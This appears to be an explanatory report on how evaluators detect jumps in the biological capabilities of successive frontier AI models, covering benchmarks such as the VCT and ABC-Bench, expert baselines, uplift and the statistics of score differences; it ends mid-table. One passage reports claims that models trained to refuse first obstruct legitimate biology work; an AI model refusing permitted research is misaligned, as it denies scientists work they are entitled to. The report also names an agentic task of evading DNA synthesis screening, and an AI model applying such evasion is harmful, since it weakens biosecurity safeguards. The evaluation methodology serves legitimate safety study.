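# Detecting Jumps in the Biological Capability of Successive Frontier AI Models

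## What counts as a jump in biological capability?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available when its developer releases it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a general-purpose model as one that can perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts. Such a model can write code, draft letters and answer questions about viruses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known developers. A generation is a released model considered as the successor to an earlier one, usually from the same developer, as GPT-5.5 succeeded GPT-5.4 at OpenAI.

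Around the time a new model is released, its developer, and often a government institute or an outside group, tests it on biology tasks to see whether it can do something, dangerous or useful, that earlier models could not. The question became more pressing in 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to attack computer systems caused alarm and people who work on biological risk began to ask whether their field was next. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, which develops virology and other tests, anticipated "a Mythos moment for AI and Bio". Recognising such a moment requires some agreement on what would count as one, and people use "jump" in at least three senses.

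### The skills that evaluators test

Knowledge, the simplest of the skills, covers facts and concepts, including those that only a handful of specialists hold. Troubleshooting means working out why an experiment failed and what to change. In human biologists, it depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people normally learn at the bench rather than from books. The Virology Capabilities Test is a widely used measure of this skill. Experimental planning means choosing which experiments to do and in what order. In April 2026, the non-profit SecureBio examined two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 and gave one of them a set of samples and a research aim. The experiments the model proposed largely matched a real follow-up study that was still unpublished.

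Computational design means using a computer to create a new biological sequence or structure, such as a protein that binds a given target. It has mostly been done with specialised software called biological design tools, which learn from biological data rather than general text. The best-known example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. These tools are hard for non-specialists to use. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes how its writer, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, soon got lost in AlphaFold's results. Frontier models now lower that barrier because they can operate such tools for a user and explain the output in ordinary language.

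Evaluators therefore test tool use separately, with agentic evaluations in which the model uses software to carry out a task of several steps. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, distinguishes tests of whether a model knows how to do a step from tests of whether it can do the step unaided. A model can do well on one kind and poorly on the other. SecureBio's reviewers found that GPT-5.5 reasoned well about the biology in agentic tasks but sometimes lost marks because its scripts were badly indented.

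All of these skills are dual-use, because the biology is the same whether the purpose is beneficial research or harm. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes how researchers used AI models of proteins during the Covid-19 pandemic to predict immune escape and speed up vaccine development. The same predictions would be useful to someone who wanted a virus to escape immunity. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) says that the ability of the company's own products to reason over biological data and guide laboratory experiments drives scientific progress, but could also help people with minimal expertise recreate known threats.

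Watching how people use a model does not always reveal their purpose. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* describes a report in which Anthropic identified about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity over 30 days. The people in the report's case studies were working scientists, and the company could not be certain whether they intended harm.

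### Score, capability, uplift and risk

Inferring that a new model is more dangerous because it scored higher takes several steps, and each can fail. People discussing a new model often skip these steps.

A score is the result of one model on one benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, under one set of conditions. Behind it lies latent capability, the underlying ability that evaluators hope the score reveals and that nobody can observe directly. The two can part in either direction. Opus 4, an Anthropic model, refused over 90% of the questions in a SecureBio test on high-concern pathogens, yet it outscored the pre-release GPT-5.5 on the questions that it did answer. If the graders had counted each refusal as a wrong answer, Opus 4 would have ended below 10%, which would have been a poor guide to what it knew. (The comparison on the remaining questions is not clean either, since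 those may have been the easier ones.)

Benchmark scores can also overstate a model's biological ability. Chan and colleagues warn that a model can solve some benchmarks built on genetic sequences by using crude statistical features, such as sequence length, and hardly any biology. Even a sound score on one kind of task may not predict performance on another. Humanity's Last Exam, a hard general test, came with a caution that success on expert-level questions is no evidence of a broader ability to work autonomously, as *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) recounts.

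Uplift is how much better people perform a task with an AI model than without it. Because it depends on the person as well as the model, evaluators cannot measure it from the model's output alone. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study, led from Amazon, in which non-experts wrote plans for imagined chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some had a model's help, while others had only public tools such as a search engine. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. By one measure, the study found expert-quality instruction in every domain, but it confirmed uplift only in the radiological one.

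A search engine may already give people most of the help they need, which would explain part of such a result. People may also fail to get a model's best answers, or fail to recognise a good answer when they see one. Figures in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* give some sign of this. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI help scored 28%, while recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. The novices may have had older models, so the gap probably overstates how much help they missed. They still gained from using a model, although the models' own scores were a bad estimate of how much. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), who ran the study of novices, found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that, across a wider set of computer-based tasks, novices with a model were about four times as accurate as those with only the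 internet.

Uplift also varies with the user. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers, while specialists mainly gain speed. A new generation of models could therefore help one group a great deal without helping another.

Risk to the world also depends on who wants to do harm, whether they can get materials and laboratory access, and which safeguards stand in the way. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) says that uplift in information alone may not overcome the practical obstacles. As evidence that skill is not the only constraint, Transformer points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences each year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history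 remains the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. This is a good argument against assuming that risk rises in proportion to uplift, but a weaker one for complacency, because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries about people who have the motive but lack the skill, and those are the people a capable model would help. Bengio and colleagues identify translating demonstrated capabilities into risk estimates as the main gap in the evidence.

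A jump in biological capability is an increase in what models can do, which evaluators infer from scores. Such a jump does not establish how large the uplift or the risk is.

### Three senses of a jump

In the most literal sense, a jump, or step change, is a gain in latent capability larger than expected from the earlier trend and its normal scatter. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) calls the comparison of a new model with previously evaluated ones a relative capability assessment. Identifying a jump takes more than this, because one earlier model is enough to show a difference but several are needed to establish a trend.

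A developer deciding on safeguards needs to know whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. This is a level of ability, set in advance by a developer or authority, at which stronger safeguards are required. Whether the model reached that level ahead of the trend or on it is almost irrelevant to the decision. The thresholds that the large developers had published by May 2025 were mostly variations on the idea that the model can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat.

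In the remaining sense, a model makes a jump when it succeeds on a kind of task where earlier models failed, rather than when it improves by a certain amount. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) ask what benchmark data can reveal about things AI can do now but could not do before.

A model can easily show a jump in one of these senses but not in another, as an invented series of scores illustrates. Suppose that a developer runs seven generations of its model on a benchmark of 100 one-point items, of which 90 are questions about laboratory work and ten are design tasks that require software tools. The developer has set its threshold at 60 points, although real thresholds describe an ability rather than a score on a single test. Suppose also that repeated runs differ by at most one point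 and that the scores accurately reflect latent capability, which cannot be assumed in practice.

| Generation | Score | Gain over predecessor | Design tasks solved (of 10) | Sense in which it is a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | – | 0 | – |
| 2 | 36 | 5 | 0 | none |
| 3 | 40 | 4 | 0 | none |
| 4 | 44 | 4 | 0 | none |
| 5 | 54 | 10 | 0 | gain above the trend |
| 6 | 58 | 4 | 3 | new kind of task |
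| 7 | 62 | 4 | 3 | threshold crossed |

Generation 5 gains 10 points where its predecessors gained 4 or 5, so it lies well above the trend. It is still below the threshold of 60 and, like the earlier models, fails all ten design tasks. Generation 6 gains an ordinary 4 points and also stays below the threshold, but it is the first to solve any design task, which an evaluator who looked only at the total would have missed. Generation 7 gains another 4 points, as expected, and solves no more design tasks than generation 6, but it crosses the threshold, which obliges the developer to act.

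A single model can satisfy all three descriptions at once, but each requires different evidence. A claim about the trend requires a long series of comparable results, one about a threshold requires only the new model's results and a well-chosen threshold, and one about a new kind of task requires results for each item.

Each definition of a jump also depends on a choice that the evaluator can make badly. The trend depends on how far back the evaluator starts the series. A threshold for uplift depends on what the model's help is compared with. Some developers use the tools of a fixed past year, and others use whatever is publicly available now. An evaluator who divides tasks into fine enough categories can find a new kind of task in almost any release.

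### Missed jumps and false alarms

An evaluator can miss a real jump or report one that didn't happen. If the evaluator misses a jump, the developer releases the new model with safeguards that suited its predecessor but are too weak for it. The harm depends partly on whether anyone can correct the mistake. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can add filters or withdraw access once the mistake is discovered. If the developer has published the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run a copy, no one can enforce monitoring, withdrawal or the screening of outputs, as Chan and colleagues point out.

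A false alarm restricts useful biology. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, a company's account of its own test, argues that models disrupt legitimate work when they are trained to refuse first, and quotes one bioengineer whose "daily experience is one of frustration" with frontier AI. This testimony comes from people with an interest in looser limits, and it does not measure how much research has been lost. Excessive secrecy can also hamper public-health preparedness and independent safety research, which is why *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends controls on dangerous capabilities, users and actions over restrictions on whole fields of science. False alarms also reduce trust in warnings. People who have seen several false alarms will discount the next warning, even if it is correct.

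Bengio and colleagues call a wider version of this problem an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. In 2025 several developers leaned towards caution, releasing models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. That is a lower bar than showing that such help exists. Their caution looks defensible because the worst missed jump would be much worse than the worst false alarm, but it still obstructs research.

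With the same evidence, a lower threshold for raising the alarm catches more real jumps but also produces more false alarms. Reducing both missed jumps and false alarms requires better evidence. Gupta and colleagues ease the tradeoff by separating preliminary screening signals from confirmed findings, so that an early result can prompt a closer look before anyone treats it as conclusive.

Much of that evidence concerns ways a new model can score higher without a jump in capability. It may have scored higher by chance. The evaluators may have tested it under different conditions from its predecessors, or the answers may have leaked into its training data. The scoring rule may have turned a small difference into a large one. Or the model may be better, but only by about as much as the trend suggested.

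## Which tests produce the evidence, and what does each one measure?

Most published claims about what a new model can do in biology rest on a small group of tests. Some are sets of questions with known answers, and others are agentic evaluations. The tests also differ in how strict the grading is and which people the model is compared with, so a ten-point rise can mean different things on different tests.

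### Troubleshooting questions and their marking

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) consists of 322 questions about practical virology, 221 of which include an image. Each describes a laboratory situation, and the test-taker has to work out what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. (AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) puts the number of experts at 57.) Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then dropped the questions that non-experts could answer with a web search, leaving the final 322. The designers left out general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that they judged too hazardous.

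SecureBio recommends a demanding format called multiple-response. Each question comes with several statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from a developer that publishes its models' weights, gives the rule as a formula:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\hat{S}_i = S_i]$$

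Here $N$ is the number of questions, $S_i$ is the set of correct statements for question $i$, and $\hat{S}_i$ is the set the model selected. The bracket equals 1 if the two sets match exactly and 0 otherwise.

Under this rule, a random guess is rarely correct. Reflection AI's version of the test has four to ten statements per question, which gives 15 to 1,023 possible non-empty selections.

The rule also makes scores look low and can magnify differences between them. Suppose someone judges each statement correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of getting all six statements in a question right is then $p^6$, which is about 23% at 78% accuracy per statement and about 43% at 87%. A nine-point improvement in judging statements therefore nearly doubles the score. Statements about the same experiment are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it is a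 good reason not to read a doubled score as doubled knowledge.

SecureBio has since built two more tests modelled on the VCT. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) has 200 text-only questions on methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) has 100 questions on practical work with pathogens that a panel of experts considered especially open to misuse. If a new model gains as much on the MBCT as on the HPCT, it has probably become better at laboratory biology in general. A gain on the HPCT alone would suggest an improvement specific to dangerous pathogens, or a change in what the model is willing to answer.

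World Class Biology (WCB) has 96 questions about knowledge that only a handful of specialists hold. The model answers in its own words, so it gets no help from a list of statements, but its score depends on the graders' judgement as well as on its answer. Graders use a rubric that lists what a correct answer must contain and which errors disqualify it. When Reflection AI ran the test, three language models graded the answers, and the majority decided. The questions belong to only 46 scenarios, so a model that misunderstands one scenario may get several questions wrong.

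SecureBio's *2025 in Review* notes that the MBCT, HPCT and WCB are not public. Their answers are therefore less likely to have leaked into training data, but outside researchers cannot readily check the questions for mistakes.

A high score on the VCT or HPCT shows that a model gives good advice when someone describes a problem well. It doesn't show that a user can describe the problem that well or carry out the advice. SecureBio accepts that asking such detailed questions takes some expertise, but replies that manuals, tutorials and the same AI models can bring a beginner to the point where those questions arise. It also points out that the VCT does not measure hazardousness as such.

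Scores reported under the same test name can come from different sets of questions. A second version of the VCT, released in July 2026, has 279 questions, of which 107 need no image, and Reflection AI used only those 107. A score on them does not belong in the same series as a score on the original 322 questions.

### Where the expert baselines come from

An expert baseline is the score of human specialists on the same questions. For the VCT, SecureBio gave each virologist only questions from their declared specialties. According to AI Frontiers, the virologists had not written or reviewed those questions. They could use the internet, and they scored 22.1% on average.

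Because virologists specialise in particular viruses and techniques, SecureBio divided the questions among them by expertise. Someone who has spent years on one method may never have used another, so a baseline from the whole test would mostly have measured breadth of experience. SecureBio wanted to measure how experts perform on the methods they consider their strongest, which is a harder standard for a model to beat. Dividing the questions also spared each expert from answering hundreds of them.

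The experts' 22.1% is an average over different sets of questions, whereas a model's score usually covers the entire test. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole VCT, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. SecureBio therefore also compares the model with each expert on that expert's set of questions and counts how many experts the model beats. o3 outperformed 94% of them.

This is a better comparison, though some of the experts answered very few questions. SecureBio reported that the pre-release GPT-5.5 outscored all but one of the experts on the WCB, and that this expert had answered only two questions. Two questions are too few to support any conclusion, and a model's win over an expert who answered only a handful is also weak evidence.

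The published figures for the other tests are also imprecise, because they give only upper limits on expert scores. Reflection AI, citing SecureBio, reports that 33% on the MBCT and 31% on the HPCT are above the median expert's score, which could be a good deal lower. Similarly, 14% on the WCB is above the mean score of the biologists with doctorates who took it. A model that scores 48% on the MBCT is therefore at least 15 points ahead of the median expert.

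Human experts scored lower on the VCT than SecureBio expected. Each answer is the consensus of a few virologists, which individuals often failed to match. SecureBio thinks that models do well because their training data contains the scattered advice of many specialists, a form of the wisdom of the crowd. That seems plausible, but it means that a model can beat the experts by agreeing with the consensus more often, without necessarily being a better virologist. SecureBio also found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the official answer. If the models are right about any of these, a better model will lose marks for correct answers.

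An evaluator can detect a jump by comparing a model with its predecessor, without any human scores. The human baseline helps evaluators judge what level the model has reached, which matters most for capability thresholds, but it stops being much help once successive generations have all passed it.

### Broader tests of knowledge and research skill

WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has 1,273 multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could contribute to harm. In a critique from Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) say that many of the questions resemble a science quiz more than real work. They suggest this is because the test's designers wanted to help developers make models "unlearn" hazardous information, rather than to measure practical skill. AI Frontiers gives an expert baseline of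 60% for WMDP. A low score is good evidence that a model lacks the relevant background knowledge, while a high score shows that it has the knowledge but not that it can apply it.

LAB-Bench (2024) covers ordinary biological research, including finding information in papers, reading figures and tables, searching databases, working with DNA sequences and troubleshooting protocols. Its questions are also multiple-choice. In one part, ProtocolQA, the task is to find an error that the designers introduced into a laboratory protocol. Experts averaged 79% on this part, according to AI Frontiers. Ho and Berg doubt that such artificial errors resemble the ones people make. They add that someone with bad intentions could look up the correct protocol. That is a fair objection to using ProtocolQA to measure danger, but not to using it to measure whether a model can spot mistakes.

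*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) is a harder successor to LAB-Bench, with 1,912 tasks. It replaces most of the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones and adds new families of tasks, such as finding information in patents and clinical trials. Another new family tests how well the model assesses the quality of sources by asking it to explain why a panel of experts excluded a study from a systematic review.

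Some design tasks have many correct answers, so Laurent and colleagues wrote programs that check whether an answer works rather than matching it against a single solution. If the model designs primers, short pieces of DNA that start a copying reaction, the program simulates the reaction with them.

The questions about figures and tables come in three versions. In the easiest, the model receives an image of the figure or table. In the next, it receives the whole paper and must find the figure or table, and in the hardest it must find the paper too. Comparing the versions makes it much easier to tell why a score rose. A model that improves on all three may have become better at reading figures and tables, but if it improves only on the hardest, it has become better at searching.

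The total of 1,912 tasks makes the results for any particular skill seem more informative than they are. The 400 tasks on DNA sequences come from 20 templates with 20 variants each, so a model that masters one template could solve 20 more tasks at once. The family on end-to-end cloning, in which a model designs a complete procedure for putting a piece of DNA into a new setting, has only 14 tasks, so solving one more raises the family's score by about seven percentage points.

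The same models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on LABBench2 than on the matching parts of LAB-Bench because LABBench2 is harder. An evaluator who joined the two tests into one series would see what looked like a large drop in ability.

### Agentic evaluations

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight frontier models as agents on three tasks: designing DNA fragments for assembly, evading the screening that DNA synthesis companies apply to orders, and writing code for a liquid-handling robot. The models had programming tools and, for two of the tasks, web search. Each model attempted each task ten times. Programs check each submission against several criteria and give partial credit for each one met, so a score of 1 on a task means that the submission met all of them.

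To obtain a baseline, Liu and colleagues recruited people with a doctorate in a relevant field or equivalent industry experience, as well as at least a year of work in molecular biology and two years of experience with Python. Participants had up to five hours for each task and received $200 for each one they finished. They were not allowed to use AI, which the researchers checked with screenshots and by comparing the submissions with answers from AI models. Not everyone did every task, so each task had between 9 and 13 scored submissions.

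| ABC-Bench task | Scored expert submissions | Mean expert score (with standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment design | 12 | 0.33 ± 0.12 |
| Screening evasion | 13 | 0.22 ± 0.07 |
| Liquid-handling robot | 9 | 0.20 ± 0.09 |

All eight models beat the median expert on every task for which they produced a score, though several refused every attempt at screening evasion and so have no score for it. The experts worked for 175 hours in total, close to the limit of five hours per submission, but Liu and colleagues believe the test understated their ability. All three tasks require programming, and some experts lost points for coding mistakes. At work, a biologist would probably design DNA fragments with dedicated software or by hand. The researchers also suspect that feedback after one task would have helped the experts use their time better on the next. The gap between models and experts therefore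 partly reflects the models' advantage in programming. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* suggests that screening evasion may be the most informative comparison, because it depends more on biological creativity and the experts were most competitive on it.

Because there are so few experts, a small difference in score can also produce a large difference in percentile. On fragment design, Kimi K2.5 scored 0.75 and Qwen3.5 scored 0.76, which is not a meaningful difference. But Kimi K2.5 placed at the 58th percentile of experts and Qwen3.5 at the 92nd, apparently because four of the 12 experts scored within that interval. If these had been successive models from one developer, the percentiles would have wrongly suggested a jump in capability.

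The choice of scoring rule can have a similar effect. Reflection AI ran the fragment-design task on its Beam model and counted a design only if it passed all four checks, with no partial credit. Beam passed on 23 of 28 completed attempts (82.1%). Four of its five failures were designs that lacked a required feature, some of which might have earned partial credit under Liu and colleagues' scoring. Reflection AI also reports that Beam solved all ten target sequences at least once in three attempts. This count is better for spotting a new kind of success, while the pass rate shows how reliable the success is.

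Liu and colleagues checked one of the tasks in a real laboratory. They had o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model, write the code for a robot, and a human assistant passed on any error messages until the code ran. All three experiments assembled the DNA correctly. The model did better than in the simulation, perhaps because it had not always checked its own work there. This is useful evidence that the robot task measures something real. But the procedure was standard, the kit was commercial, and a person prepared the equipment, so the results provide little evidence about longer or less familiar work.

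SecureBio's other main agentic test, ABLE, has nine protein design tasks. One is to plan the whole workflow, and the rest are individual steps, such as finding a protein's structure, choosing a design tool, generating variants and selecting the best of them. A model grades the plan with a rubric, while most of the other answers have to match reference answers. Only three of the nine tasks have human expert baselines. Because each step has its own score, an evaluator can see which ones a new model has learned to do. But no one makes the resulting proteins, and other AI tools estimate whether the designs would work. A high score therefore shows skill in using protein design tools, but the proteins could still fail.

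### The research-level tests of 2026

Several newer tests come closer to research itself. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* introduces ReproBAIT, in which an agent reads the scientific paper on a biological AI tool and has to reproduce the tool. The score is the share of the original tool's published performance that the agent's version achieves. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited group in June 2026, averaged 82%. Because the original tool is the baseline, the test doesn't require recruiting experts for days of work, and an agent that builds a better tool can score above 100%. However, the test measures something close to machine-learning engineering, so a model could improve its score without learning much biology.

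LifeSciBench covers applied research across several fields of biology and stages of drug discovery. Its tasks fall into seven kinds of work, including handling evidence. Experts wrote the rubrics, which give credit for valid reasoning and considering the relevant evidence as well as for the conclusion, so it is harder to score well by luck than on a multiple-choice test. BixBench3 belongs to a series of tests on data analysis. In the original BixBench, described by Liu and colleagues, agents answer questions about how to carry out bioinformatics analyses and may write their own code.

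OpenAI's exploratory Bio-Probe uses 21 unpublished experimental results. These are unlikely to be in a model's training data, which makes the test useful for distinguishing reasoning from memory. However, if each result counts as one item, a single extra success raises the score by almost five percentage points. Unpublished results are scarce, so such tests will probably remain small.

### The case against developers' biorisk tests

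Ho and Berg made the most direct challenge to these tests as evidence of danger in a June 2025 review of eight AI developers' biological-risk evaluations. Automatically graded tests with fixed questions made up about 40% of the evaluations at Anthropic, half of those at OpenAI and 80% of those at Google DeepMind. Ho and Berg considered the VCT much more informative than LAB-Bench or WMDP because it tests practical knowledge of virology that is hard to find in print. But they argued that even the VCT is very different from the real task. A model that does badly on such tests probably adds little risk, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous.

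Developers' other evaluations were hard to judge because the developers disclosed little about them. Ho and Berg give the example of a trial in which Anthropic measured whether its Opus 4 model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. One of Anthropic's thresholds for concern was a fivefold improvement over the 25% scored by a group that had only the internet. Taken literally, this would require a score of 125%. That might make sense if the scale went above 100%, but Anthropic's published description did not say whether it did. Developers can reasonably keep dangerous details secret, but disclosing the range of a scale would pose little risk.

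Ho and Berg also thought that the tests did not address the strongest sceptics' objections. Some sceptics argue that the main obstacle is physical skill gained at the bench, and others point to the difficulty of getting access to a suitable laboratory. On-screen questions measure neither. Ho and Berg suspected that sceptics exaggerate the importance of physical skill, and noted that many people already have access to laboratories. They concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but did make this hard to rule out. They therefore supported Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Opus 4.

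Test designers do not claim that any one test measures the whole risk. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's work, Cai (2025) explains that each test should measure one specific capability, so that evaluators can combine several tests to cover the abilities a particular threat requires and recombine them if the threat changes. Cai also says the VCT is limited because it involves only a single exchange with the model. SecureBio describes ABC-Bench as covering "a narrow slice" of what someone would need, and says its results do not show that AI has definitively lowered the threshold for developing a biological weapon.

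This is a good answer to the complaint that each test is narrow. For detecting a jump in capability, narrowness is an advantage, because the evaluator knows what has improved. The answer is weaker for assessing risk, because success at separate steps does not guarantee success at the whole sequence. If a model succeeded at each of ten steps 90% of the time, independently, it would complete all ten only about 35% of the time. A capable person could raise that figure by repairing some of the failures, but tests of a model alone cannot measure how often this would happen. Tests on a computer also cannot settle the argument about physical skill.

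Ho and Berg found that, except on the common public tests, people rarely knew how one developer's model would perform on another developer's evaluation. Without such comparisons, nobody can say whether a new model is better than other developers' models or only better than its predecessor. SecureBio's reports have since filled part of this gap by running the same tests on models from several developers.

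### The tests compared

The last column below shows which sense of "jump" each test could provide evidence for. "Threshold" means only that the result is relevant to whether a model has crossed a threshold, since no single score is enough to establish that.

| Test | Format and scoring | Expert baseline or other reference | Kind of jump it could detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 322 questions, many with images; all correct statements required | 22.1% on average, within experts' own specialties | Gain above the trend in troubleshooting; threshold |
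| MBCT | 200 text questions; same rule | 33% is above the median expert | Gain above the trend in general laboratory knowledge |
| HPCT | 100 text questions; same rule | 31% is above the median expert | Gain above the trend on high-concern pathogens; threshold |
| WCB | 96 open questions; rubric | 14% is above the mean expert | Gain above the trend in rare knowledge |
| WMDP-Bio | 1,273 multiple-choice questions | 60% for WMDP | Gain above the trend in background knowledge, among weaker models |
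| LAB-Bench | Multiple-choice questions on research skills | 79% on ProtocolQA | Gain above the trend, among weaker models |
| LABBench2 | 1,912 tasks, mostly open; some checked by programs | Scores on the matching parts of LAB-Bench | Gain above the trend; new kind of task, if read family by family |
| ABC-Bench | Three agentic tasks; partial credit | Means of 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20 | New kind of task; threshold |
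| ABLE | Nine protein-design tasks; rubric and reference answers | Experts on three tasks only | New kind of task, step by step |
| ReproBAIT | Reproduction of published biological AI tools | The original tool's performance | Gain above the trend; new kind of task |
| LifeSciBench | Applied research tasks; rubrics | Expert-written rubrics | New kind of task, if read by type of work |

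## How large must a difference between two models be before it is more than noise?

If a new model scores four points higher than its predecessor on the VCT, the gain may be luck. The model may have answered unusually well on that run, or the test may happen to contain questions that suit it. On a test of that size, chance alone is unlikely to produce an observed gain of about five points, and the true improvement has to be about seven points for the test to detect it reliably.

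### Two sources of chance variation

Language models generate text partly at random, so a model can answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls this prediction noise. An evaluator can reduce it by running the test several times and averaging the scores.

The choice of questions also adds variation, which Wang calls data noise. If the VCT's designers had written a different set of 322 equally good questions, the same model would have scored somewhat higher or lower. Repeating the original test never reveals this variation, because the questions stay the same.

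The 322 virology questions are meant to measure practical virology in general, so a conclusion about that wider skill has to allow for both kinds of noise. An evaluator can ignore data noise if the only goal is to measure how well a model does on these exact questions. Wang gives the example of a driving test whose questions are public because drivers are meant to know them.

The statistics are old, but evaluators of language models rarely used them before Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set them out. Miller treats the items as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool. The standard error is roughly how far the observed score typically lies from the score on the whole pool:

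$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{run}}/K}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of items and $K$ is the number of runs. The term $\sigma^2_{\text{item}}$ measures how much the model's long-run success rate varies from item to item, and $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$ measures how much its answers to the same item vary between runs. Extra runs shrink only the run term. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

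SecureBio screened the VCT's questions for difficulty, so the final 322 are not the random sample the formula assumes. The formula accounts for chance in which questions were drawn but not for bias in how the designers chose them, so it gives a lower limit on the uncertainty about the wider skill.

### How 2.8 points and 0.3 points can both be right

SecureBio reports that a pre-release GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% ± 0.3% on the VCT over ten or more runs. For a single run with right-or-wrong marking, the two variances add up to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the score, so the standard error is

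$$\sqrt{\frac{0.52 \times 0.48}{322}} \approx 0.028$$

or 2.8 points, about nine times SecureBio's figure.

SecureBio does not define its ±, but it almost certainly describes variation between runs, and is most likely the standard error of the average over those runs. At 0.3 points, it is too small to be item-sampling error, which would only be that low if the test had nearly 28,000 questions. Even wrongly counting the 3,220 answers from ten runs as separate questions would give an error of 0.9 points.

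The figures measure different kinds of variation. If SecureBio ran the same 322 questions another ten times, the average would probably be within a few tenths of a point of 52%. The score could easily differ by three or four points if SecureBio wrote 322 new questions of the same kind.

Averaging over ten runs helps little here. If the ± is a standard error over ten runs, single runs differ by only about one point, and averaging them lowers the item-sampling error from 2.8 points to about 2.6. The 95% interval for the wider skill still runs from about 47% to 57%.

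Wang criticises benchmark builders who base their confidence intervals only on noise between runs. Two models scoring 52% ± 0.3% and 53% ± 0.3% differ by about three questions, though the intervals make them look well separated.

### Comparing two models on the same items

When two models answer the same questions, an evaluator can compare them question by question. A question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other, and this paired comparison cancels out much of that shared difficulty.

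Give each item +1 if only the new model is right, −1 if only the old one is, and 0 if they agree. The average of these values is the difference in score. Suppose the new model leads by 4 points and the two disagree on 20% of 322 items. The new model is then right alone on about 39 items and the old one on about 26, while the remaining 257 favour neither. Squaring the values gives 1 for every disagreement and 0 for every agreement, so their variance is the share of disagreements minus the square of the average:

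$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.20 - 0.04^2}{322}} \approx 0.025 \qquad z = \frac{0.04}{0.025} \approx 1.6$$

The $z$ value is the difference divided by its standard error. By convention, evaluators call a difference significant when $z$ exceeds 1.96 in either direction, which happens by chance in 5% of comparisons between equally good models. A $z$ of at least 1.6 in either direction happens by chance about 11% of the time. The 95% interval for the true difference runs from about −1 to 9 points, so the new model may be a good deal better or slightly worse.

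An evaluator who treated the two scores as independent samples would combine two errors of 2.8 points into one of 3.9 and get a $z$ of only 1.0. Pairing requires no extra testing, but it does require item-level results, which an outsider who sees only the total scores doesn't have.

Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that the standard error of a paired difference was usually close to that of a single model's score, which would be 2.8 points on the VCT. For two models that score near 50%, this means that one is right and the other wrong on about a quarter of the items. Wang's main examples come from coding and mathematics, so this rule of thumb is only a guide for biology.

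Some gains between generations are large enough to distinguish from noise even without pairing. SecureBio measured 35% for OpenAI's o1 on the VCT and 44% for o3, according to Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* An unpaired comparison of these scores, which differ by nine points, gives a $z$ of about 2.3.

### The smallest difference a test can detect

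Failing to find a significant difference is not the same as finding no improvement. Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. The true difference must then exceed the 1.96 threshold by another 0.84 standard errors, so that four results in five land above it. With a standard error of 2.5 points, this gives

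$$(1.96 + 0.84) \times 2.5 \approx 7 \text{ points}$$

A model that was truly 4 points better on the VCT would show a significant gain only about 36% of the time, so a result of "no significant change" is weak evidence that the model has not improved.

The table below applies the same calculation to other tests, assuming that each model is run once, that the two models disagree on 20% of the items, and that the items are independent.

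| Test | Items | Standard error of a 50% score (points) | Smallest difference detectable with 80% power (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 1,273 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
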